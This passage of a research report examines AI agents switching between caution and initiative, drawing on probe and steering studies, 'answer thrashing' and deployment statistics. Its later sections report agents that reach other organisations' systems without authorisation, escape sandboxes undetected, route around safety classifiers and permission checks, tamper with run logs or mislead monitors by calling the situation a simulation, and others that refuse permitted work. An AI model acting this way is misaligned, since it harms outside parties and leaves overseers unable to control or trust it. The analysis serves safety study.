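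The memories may explain this. While the agent was collecting them, simulated users repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence, so an agent that later acts quickly because it remembers this preference may be doing what its users want. To separate this from an effect of the edit, the pilot would have needed an agent that collected the same memories under the original description. The pilot also had no condition that restored the description and cleared the memories.

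A second pilot collected 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured how far each was from the original agent's answer to the same problem. On average, the difference in meaning after the restoration was still about 80 per cent of what it had been before. But the restored agents were about as far from the original as agents that had the edited description and no memories. Tallam acknowledges that any change of context might move the answers that far. Answer length also affected a second measure, which counted changes to the text. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration.

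The second pilot has a more basic problem as a test for hysteresis. Its memories were 50 technical questions and answers written in advance, so they couldn't contain any trace of the edit. The restored agent apparently read the same text as an agent with the same 50 items whose description had never changed. If so, any difference from the original agent would come from the items, not from changing the description and restoring it. Tallam plans a larger study with a cleared-memory condition and neutral filler text of equal length.

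### An emotional state with memory built in

Developers can also give an agent hysteresis on purpose. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) added a numerical emotional state to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Separate software estimated the emotional tone of each turn, updated the state and described the new state in the next prompt.

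If aₜ is the state, âₜ the tone of the current turn and uₜ the speed at which the state is changing, the update is

uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(âₜ − aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁

The constant μ sets the state's inertia. When μ is 0.95, the state mostly continues in its current direction and responds only slightly to the latest turn. Every agent went through the same 25-turn conversation, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Each condition had five runs.

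| Condition | Area | Runs in which the state became positive again |
|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Stored state, μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Stored state, μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| Stored state, μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

More inertia gave a larger area, and with too much inertia the agent stayed negative long after the conversation had become friendly. This is a useful demonstration of control but weak evidence about what language models do by themselves. The memory measured by the test is built into the update rule, and the area for the agent without a stored state is zero by construction.

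The area also differs from the area measured in a sweep, because Subaharan compared the fall and recovery of the emotional state over the turns of the conversation, not at equal levels of hostility. Delay and lasting memory therefore both add to it. With μ = 0, the rule copies the tone of the previous turn, so its built-in memory is only one turn long, yet the area is 4.36.

Researchers could still use such an agent to check a sweep on caution and initiative. They could give one agent a rule with known thresholds and another a simple delay, then see whether the sweep shows the right thresholds in the first and a vanishing gap in the second.

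## Looking inside the model when it alternates

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from what agents did or wrote. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also record the numbers it computes before it chooses and check them for signs of two competing drives.

### What a linear probe can show

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts some property of the situation from one of these lists:

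prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples. To look for information about risk in a coding agent's hidden state, they could record the state at several hundred steps and have people rate the risk of each step. They would then fit the formula on most of the steps and test it on the rest. If it predicts the remaining ratings well, the hidden state contains information about risk that a weighted sum can extract.

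The agent may not use information about risk even when a probe can read it from the hidden state. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state rise equally with risk, but the second has ten times as much noise, and the agent's choice depends only on the second. A probe will give the first about 100 times as much weight, so it will predict risk very well from a number that has no influence on the choice. To find out what does influence the choice, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the action changes, a method called steering.

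A probe is trained on correct labels, so it may also learn to combine separate facts in the hidden state into a judgment that the model never computes. Comparing the probe with a simple rule based on the same facts helps to rule this out.

### Agents that go back and forth with one goal

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to three open-weight models on two tasks. In the first, the agent has up to 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the software keeps a map in the prompt of everything the agent has seen. In the second, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description. It has up to 15 steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for its purchase.

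The researchers counted a run as looping if it contained the pattern A-B-A-B, two actions in alternation, at least once.

| Model | Grid: runs that reached the goal | Grid: runs with a loop | Shop: average reward | Shop: runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% | 0.509 | 8.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% | 0.250 | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.293 | 29.4% |

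A threshold of one loop per run is easy to meet. An agent choosing randomly among four directions for 24 moves would produce the pattern in about 56 per cent of runs. Taken literally, the definition also covers "up, right, up, right", which can be the best route to a goal on the diagonal. Longer runs also have more chances to contain a loop. When Luo and colleagues raised the limit in the shop from 15 steps to 30, GPT-OSS-20B's loop rate rose from 36.3 to 53.3 per cent, although the other two models' rates barely changed.

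Even a genuine loop isn't evidence of two competing drives, because each task has only one goal. On the grid, a single fixed rule can produce the loop. Suppose the model rates moving right as best from one cell and moving left as best from the next. Luo and colleagues say the grid prompt contains the agent's position, the goal, the map and the state of the neighbouring cells. If it contains nothing else, an agent that has stopped discovering new cells receives the same two prompts in turn, and a model that always takes its top-rated move will go back and forth until it runs out of moves. It would do this without imitating itself, since it couldn't see its earlier moves. The shop prompt does include earlier actions, so self-imitation could contribute there.

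### The gap between represented value and chosen action

An agent could loop because it lacks information about which move is better, or because it has that information and doesn't use it. To find out which, Luo and colleagues read the model's hidden state at the end of the grid prompt. They trained a probe to predict how long the shortest route to the goal on the known map would be after each of the four moves. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by averaging the reward over 40 continuations, and trained a probe to predict which of two products was better.

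| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

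On the grid, the probe ranked the best move first in at least about 98 per cent of states, while the models chose it in 41 to 64 per cent. Luo and colleagues call this gap *value-policy dissociation*.

The probe might have done the planning itself, using the positions of the agent and the goal. To check this, the researchers compared it with a rule that counts steps to the goal and ignores obstacles. That rule fails when the agent has to detour around a known obstacle, but the probe still ranked the moves correctly. The hidden state must therefore combine obstacles and distance in some way. This is good evidence that the models had the information they needed, but weaker evidence that they had compared the four moves.

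The shop results cover a narrower set of choices, those the model made inconsistently. Luo and colleagues kept only pages where repeated sampling from the same prompt produced clicks on at least two products. On those pages, the models picked the better product 49 to 55 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The labels are also noisy. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of 40 rewards has a standard error of about 0.09, which is enough to reverse some close comparisons.

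### Steering the choice

When Luo and colleagues pushed the hidden state in the probe's direction by the amount the probe implied, the models' choices hardly changed. The example of the two noisy numbers shows how this can happen. There, the push goes almost entirely into the number that doesn't affect the choice.

Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, starts from how the hidden state changes when the value of an action changes. For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. They fitted a formula that converts a change in the probe's four predicted distances into the hidden-state change that usually accompanies it. In the two-number example, this method would push both numbers equally, including the one that matters. Natural Value Transport shifted the models' preferences more consistently than the probe's direction did, especially in later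 layers. Random pushes of the same size didn't reproduce the effect consistently.

The researchers then steered whole runs. At each decision, the probe selected the better action and the new method pushed the model towards it.

| Task and model | Success rate or reward | Runs with a loop | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
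| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% |

All the results improved, but each grid figure comes from only 100 maps, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain of six points could be chance. The software also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the highest-scored legal move. If the unsteered runs lacked this correction, the correction may account for part of the gain. Most loops on the grid remained, which suggests that the steering was too weak or missed part of the cause.

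Pushing the models towards the probe's choices unsurprisingly helped, since the probe had learned from correct distances. The more informative result is that the direction that best reveals value is poor at changing the choice. An analyst who finds a clear "caution" signal in a coding agent therefore can't assume that the signal restrains the agent.

One observation from a commercial model is more relevant to caution and initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same parameters, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Readings of its internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while it took them. These readings alone can't show whether a tendency towards caution was active but overridden, or whether the model recognised the transgressions without any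 tendency to hold back.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic found a more visible kind of alternation while training Claude Opus 4.6. It is called *answer thrashing*, and in it the model's written reasoning goes back and forth between two answers, often with signs of distress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the example of a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24. The model worked out 24 several times but kept stating 48, writing "I keep writing 48 by accident" and blaming a demon. Its final response derived 24 again, then gave the area as 48.

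Anthropic often saw this on problems where the training reward was faulty. In the example, the answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded 48. Two methods supported the idea that the model had memorised the wrong answer. An attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, linked "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's hidden states in words, described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

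In this example, calculation led to 24 but the stated answer kept returning to 48, so each answer seems to have had its own source. This looks different from the near tie between answers that conflicting training objectives might produce, as suggested earlier. It is the best case in this section for two tendencies being active at the same time, although they were two routes to an answer rather than two aims. Anthropic describes tracing the "say 48" feature but doesn't describe suppressing it. If memory and calculation were competing, suppressing the feature should make the model settle on 24.

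Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features related to emotion. This tool breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and unlike a probe, it needs no labels in advance. A panic feature was active during answer thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress. Anthropic estimated that this feature was genuinely active in about 0.5 per cent of training episodes, but this figure does not measure how often thrashing occurred. A frustration feature was active in some cases of thrashing, but also when the model was just stuck on an integral. Neither feature is therefore a reliable sign of alternation.

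For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than for Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of around 0.03 per cent for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but it occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic also revised its explanation, because thrashing occurred on variable names in code as well as on answers. In one case described in *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of these findings, the model tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and repeatedly produced "UseFieldNameByDefault". Memorised sequences in general can apparently cause thrashing, with or without a wrong answer key.

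This time Anthropic measured emotion concepts. According to *Section 5*, another summary, it used linear probes based on hidden states recorded on synthetic stories. Averaged over 40 cases of thrashing, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. Readings for "calm" and "content" showed the opposite pattern. Because the jump came with the error rather than before it, the jump looks more like a response to the error than its cause. The angry text that followed could also have kept the first three readings high.

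Anthropic saw similar readings when a model repeated itself in pursuit of a single aim. In one run, a tool returned no output and Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get around the problem. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, while the one for "desperate" rose gradually and then fluctuated. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that long repetition shifts a model's internal activity towards more extreme behaviour. Internal activity did change over this long series of attempts, but the attempts also kept failing, so repetition may not have been the cause.

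### Changing an answer thirty times

Anthropic later tracked a related behaviour it calls sustained uncertainty, in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the rate never exceeded 4 per cent during the later stage of that model's training. The rate had exceeded 10 per cent early in the same stage of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

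Thrashing, in which the model states one answer while trying to state another, is different from sustained uncertainty, in which it changes which answer it endorses. These figures therefore don't mean that thrashing became hundreds of times more common after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 5 example, the model worked on a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its mind 30 times as it weighed arguments for each before committing to one. This looks like one unstable decision between nearly tied options. The count also depends on how long the model deliberates, since a model that reconsidered 20 times, with an even chance of switching each time, would reverse itself about ten times.

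Frustration and indecision also varied separately across models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was prone to anxious uncertainty, while Mythos 5 showed no unusual uncertainty but had more outbursts of frustration. An analyst who used expressed distress to find alternation would therefore flag many transcripts that contain no alternation.

### What written reasoning can show

Reasoning that goes back and forth may be ordinary checking. If a model gets 24, expresses doubt, and gets 24 again by another method, that is good reason to settle on 24. Checking should add something new at each reversal, such as a different method or a forgotten condition, and it should end when the checks agree. The geometry example doesn't meet this standard because the reversals continued after the calculations agreed.

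Sometimes the model's text doesn't guide its actions. In another run, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved as stated. Anthropic reports that it claimed to give up and then kept trying. It later switched to proving a trivial special case, went through 56 versions of that approach and confidently presented an incorrect proof. A reader who took the text at face value would record a switch from persisting to giving up that didn't occur in the model's actions.

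Written hesitation isn't necessary for alternation either. The two Qwen models in Luo and colleagues' study had no dedicated thinking mode, and the prompts didn't ask for reasoning, yet both looped.

A model can also represent things internally that its text leaves out. Anthropic used an activation oracle on Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model recognised a staged blackmail scenario as a test, and found them in many transcripts whose text never mentioned testing. But it examined 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any one of them showed a sign. If the oracle gave false positives on 2 per cent of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 64 per cent of transcripts in which the model had not recognised the test. The finding shows why a text that never mentions testing is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, but estimating how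 often it did would require the oracle's false-positive rate.

Anthropic's automated audits include a score for "internal conflict", which covers tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Another model assigns the score after reading transcripts, about 2,400 for each model in the Opus 4.6 audit. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, which could mean that it has less conflict or only that it expresses less of it in writing.

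A more direct test would be to stop the model after each reversal, require an immediate answer and repeat this 30 times. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, the forced answers should match the latest conclusion. If a memorised answer dominates, they should stay at 48 even just after the model has written that the answer is 24. If the decision is nearly tied, they should be split between the two throughout. Researchers could also edit the last conclusion and see whether the answer changes with it.

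The same method would work for a coding agent that writes "I should ask first" and then deletes the directory. If replacing that sentence with "I can go ahead" doesn't change how often the agent deletes the directory, the sentence was not guiding the action.

### Two active tendencies or one unstable decision

None of these studies measured two competing aims inside a working agent. Luo and colleagues cite related work by Okcu and others (2026), who compared decoded states, inferred values and actual actions to study gaps between belief and action. Tanwar and Atanasova tested two aims directly by copying activity from specialist reward models into mixed ones, but those models only scored text.

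Researchers can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether its competing tendencies are strong or weak. Suppose the log odds of asking are c − i, where c is the strength of the agent's tendency to ask and i is the strength of its tendency to act. The agent then asks half the time whenever c and i are equal, whether both tendencies are strong or both are weak. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by removing one tendency and seeing how much the rate of asking changes.

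| Invented step | c | i | Asks | Asks after c is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting user data just before a deadline | 3 | 3 | 50% | 5% |
| Renaming a temporary file with no deadline | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 45% |

If the model instead computes only a single score for how much it favors asking over acting, that score is zero at both steps. There is then no separate tendency to remove, and changing the score by the same amount should have the same effect at both steps.

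To run this test, researchers would vary risk and urgency independently, so that some steps are high in both and some are low in both. They could write pairs of prompts that differ only in risk, or only in urgency, and record how the hidden state changes, as Luo and colleagues did with blocked cells. The labels must be based on the steps rather than the agent's choices, because a probe trained on choices would detect the coming action instead. The researchers would then remove the risk direction and the urgency direction in turn, and remove random directions of the same size as a control. If both tendencies are active, removing either direction should have a large effect where risk and urgency are both high and a small effect where both are low. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have removed the wrong direction.

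Readings over a whole run would help explain individual switches. If the reading for risk rises and falls with the agent's choices while the real risk stays the same, the agent's assessment of the task is unstable. If both readings stay high while the agent's choice changes, two tendencies may be competing. If both stay low, the agent may be choosing almost at random because neither consideration matters much. In each case, the readings should predict the next switch in held-out runs better than the rated risk and the previous action do.

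## Caution and initiative in deployed agents

Outsiders can rarely inspect the internals of a commercial agent at work, so they mostly rely on counts that companies publish, such as how often an agent asks a question, how often its user stops it, and how often it does something nobody authorised. Almost all of these counts are totals over many runs.

### Who stops the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the largest published count, from a study of Claude Code and other agents in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

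However, the comparison is based on complexity rather than risk, so it can't show whether Claude Code asks at the risky steps. Reformatting a thousand files is complicated but easy to undo, while one short command can erase a database. Anthropic itself warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Many stops also have little to do with caution. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for them, using 500,000 completed turns:

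| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only the last row clearly matches caution as this report uses the word. An agent that stops because it lacks a password, for example, has no choice. Users' reasons for interrupting agents are just as mixed. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

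### When the users change and the agent doesn't

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic explains that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

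A shift in the mix of new and experienced users can make an unchanged agent seem to change. Suppose new users account for 80 per cent of turns in one month and 40 per cent a few months later. The overall interruption rate would rise from 5.8 to 7.4 per cent, and an analyst might conclude that the agent was overstepping more often. Comparing the same users over time would not fully solve the problem, because people may also give the agent harder work as they gain experience.

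The surrounding software can have a similar effect. Claude Code requests approval by default. This can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a separate classifier decides which actions to block. The coding-tool company Cursor uses a similar classifier, which blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent often finds a safer way to proceed, and only about 7 per cent of chats interrupt the user.

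Cursor also found that its classifier gave unstable verdicts in some cases and tightened it until repeated runs agreed more often. With an unstable classifier, an agent could seem to alternate between caution and initiative even if the model proposed the same action every time.

### Doing more than the task requires

Researchers call a coding agent *overeager* if it completes a harmless task but also takes actions the user never authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this behaviour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that the benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with four agent products and six models. Products that the review classes as permissive, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, had substantially higher rates of overeager behaviour than OpenHands, which it classes as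 asking before continuing.

The rate also depended on whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs without that statement and in none with it. The review suggests that the agent was matching its behaviour to the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. But a good agent should also follow explicit limits, so this context-dependent change is partly justified. It is more worrying that the agent often went ahead when the limits were unclear.

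The 17.1 per cent could come from an agent with a consistent but faulty rule, which always oversteps in the same one-sixth or so of scenarios, or from an agent with about a one-in-six chance of overstepping in each scenario. Repeating each scenario many times with the same product and model would distinguish the two.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar overall rate, with agents overstepping in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs and 20 combinations of agent and model. Its scenarios had to pass checks for how well they distinguished between agents, so the rate doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

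### What the rates in system cards leave out

An agent can become less cautious in one way without becoming more reckless in every other way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports fewer excessive refusals than in other recent Claude models, but also some risky actions taken without permission. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that it took fewer risks on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 but wrongly refused more requests in cybersecurity tests of Claude Code. In both cases the balance between caution and initiative shifted between models, but neither comparison shows whether a model is steady within a run.

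Measured rates also depend on the unit of counting. While monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1 in internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model also started a few helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, where a completion is one response from the model. But a long run can contain hundreds of completions. If each run had 200 and the cases were independent, a rate of 0.01 per cent would affect about 2 per cent of runs. If the cases were clustered, fewer runs would be affected, but each would contain more cases.

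A low failure rate from a fresh start may also be weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it is already on a bad course. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a failure rate of 0.8 per cent on one test of destructive actions, down from 25.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. In another test, which started from a prefilled context, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of history, but it is a good reason to run the same test with and without a history.

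An agent's success rate can exclude its refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. But this figure excludes refusals, which made up 64 per cent of the model's episodes. If the refusal rate was the same in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of episodes there. The model refused in some episodes and complied in others, but the totals don't show whether it followed a rule about the request or simply varied.

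### Agents that reached real systems

The most detailed records of agents exceeding their task come from security tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

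For one of the incidents, involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder to stay within the task. It then varied how many of the agent's own turns separated the reminder from the next decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

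Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in two other incidents. The pattern is strong evidence that a recent model's own activity can weaken the effect of an instruction within a few steps, as we would expect from self-imitation. A reminder may also become less effective because it is further from the end of the text. Researchers could test this by filling the gap with neutral messages.

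The replays also overstate how often an agent would ignore a reminder in practice. An agent that stops immediately 90 per cent of the time would seldom reach the situations in the later rows. If the rates in the table applied to successive decisions, only about 1.5 per cent of runs would continue past the fourth decision.

Anthropic also paused the original run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88 per cent just after the model settled on its plan, then fell to about 15 per cent over the next 180 or so actions. It dropped to almost zero after the software first compacted the conversation, but jumped to about 40 per cent after the second compaction. The model continued its harmful course of action while its stated belief changed, so a record of its actions alone would not show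 the swing.

In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into another organisation's system. This is the closest case in these records to switching between stopping and acting, but the failing command partly explains why the agent resumed work. To judge whether this was oscillation, an analyst would need to know what happened just before each attempt to stop.

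### Does the agent stop when it thinks the setting is real?

An agent may reasonably attack a simulated system and leave a real one alone, so its belief about the setting could explain a reversal. But in these incidents the models' reading of the evidence was biased. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly judged about 1 per cent of them to be real.

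Anthropic edited the transcripts to test whether such beliefs affected the models' actions, and got a different answer for each model.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Agent continued, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% both times |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company was real | 69% → 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% → 23% |
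| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% → 0% |

Signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made it abandon its original route. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real and had assumed that it had permission, so evidence about permission mattered more. The research model's actions depended heavily on what it believed, or at least on what it wrote in its reasoning.

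Without that statement, the research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping the run, about 43 per cent of runs would stop within 100 actions. The share could instead stay near 5.5 per cent if a few runs were bound to stop and the rest were not. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### A reward that discouraged questions

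Anthropic's search for causes in training led to its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It had trained the other without these tasks and also penalised it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests.

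Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports the idea that training can make an agent more likely to put finishing its work ahead of respecting its limits. Because Anthropic changed two things at once, it doesn't show that the penalty for questions had this effect.

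### Suspecting a test

Models increasingly suspect they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found this in its own models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 per cent of episodes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

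An agent can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. A suspicious agent might ask more questions to look safe, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

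The second possibility matters for judging whether newer models are more cautious. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only in runs where they had correctly said that the setting was fake. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

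Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, although AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So a stated belief that the setting is fake is not enough to explain the behaviour.

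Such beliefs could still make an agent swing within a run, because its caution might rise and fall with its suspicion of a test while the task stayed the same. A model that considers the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of episodes would need a finer measure, such as the probability it gives at each step that the consequences are real. Researchers could then check whether changes in that probability come before changes in its actions.

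### Records that would allow a test for oscillation

None of the published totals preserves the order of an agent's choices. To run the tests described earlier, such as the regression on risk and the previous action, outsiders would need records like these:

| Record | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Every action and question, with its time and run | Alternation, drift and differences between runs |
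| The risk of each step, rated without knowledge of the agent's choice | A response to the task and an unexplained switch |
| Each action the model proposed, and whether software or a person blocked it | The model's caution and the product's |
| Approval settings and any permission from the user | A change in the agent and a change in its instructions |
| Compactions and the contents of stored memory | The effect of history and the effect of current conditions |
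| Versions of the model, its instructions and the software | A swing and an update |

The log must also be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. *Overeager Coding Agents* requires a record of every channel through which an agent could overstep, since evaluators can't score an action that isn't logged. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported agents that tried to tamper with the records of their own runs.

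Labellers should also label the actions without seeing the agent's written reasoning, at least as a check. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it treated as true the model's claims that the situation was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Even the companies don't have some of these records. For its autonomy study, Anthropic also analysed 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible and that 73 per cent had some human involvement, though the second figure is probably too high. But it couldn't reliably link the actions into runs, so it couldn't have tested their order.

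Privacy is another obstacle. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations and relied on Claude to classify them. Their system also dropped any group of actions that came from too few customers, which protects those customers but can hide unusual agents. A developer could remove the content and release each run as a series of codes, such as "high risk, asked, approved". Someone with access to the content would still have to rate the risk, and a rare sequence might identify a customer. The developer could instead run outsiders' code on its own records and publish only the results.

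Commercial secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. AISI's sandbox results include a model code-named DERWENT, but AISI did not disclose the developer, so outsiders cannot match those results to a product. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

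Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to examine the incident transcripts and question its employees. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can study the order of that agent's choices, but a single run can't show how much its behaviour would vary between runs.
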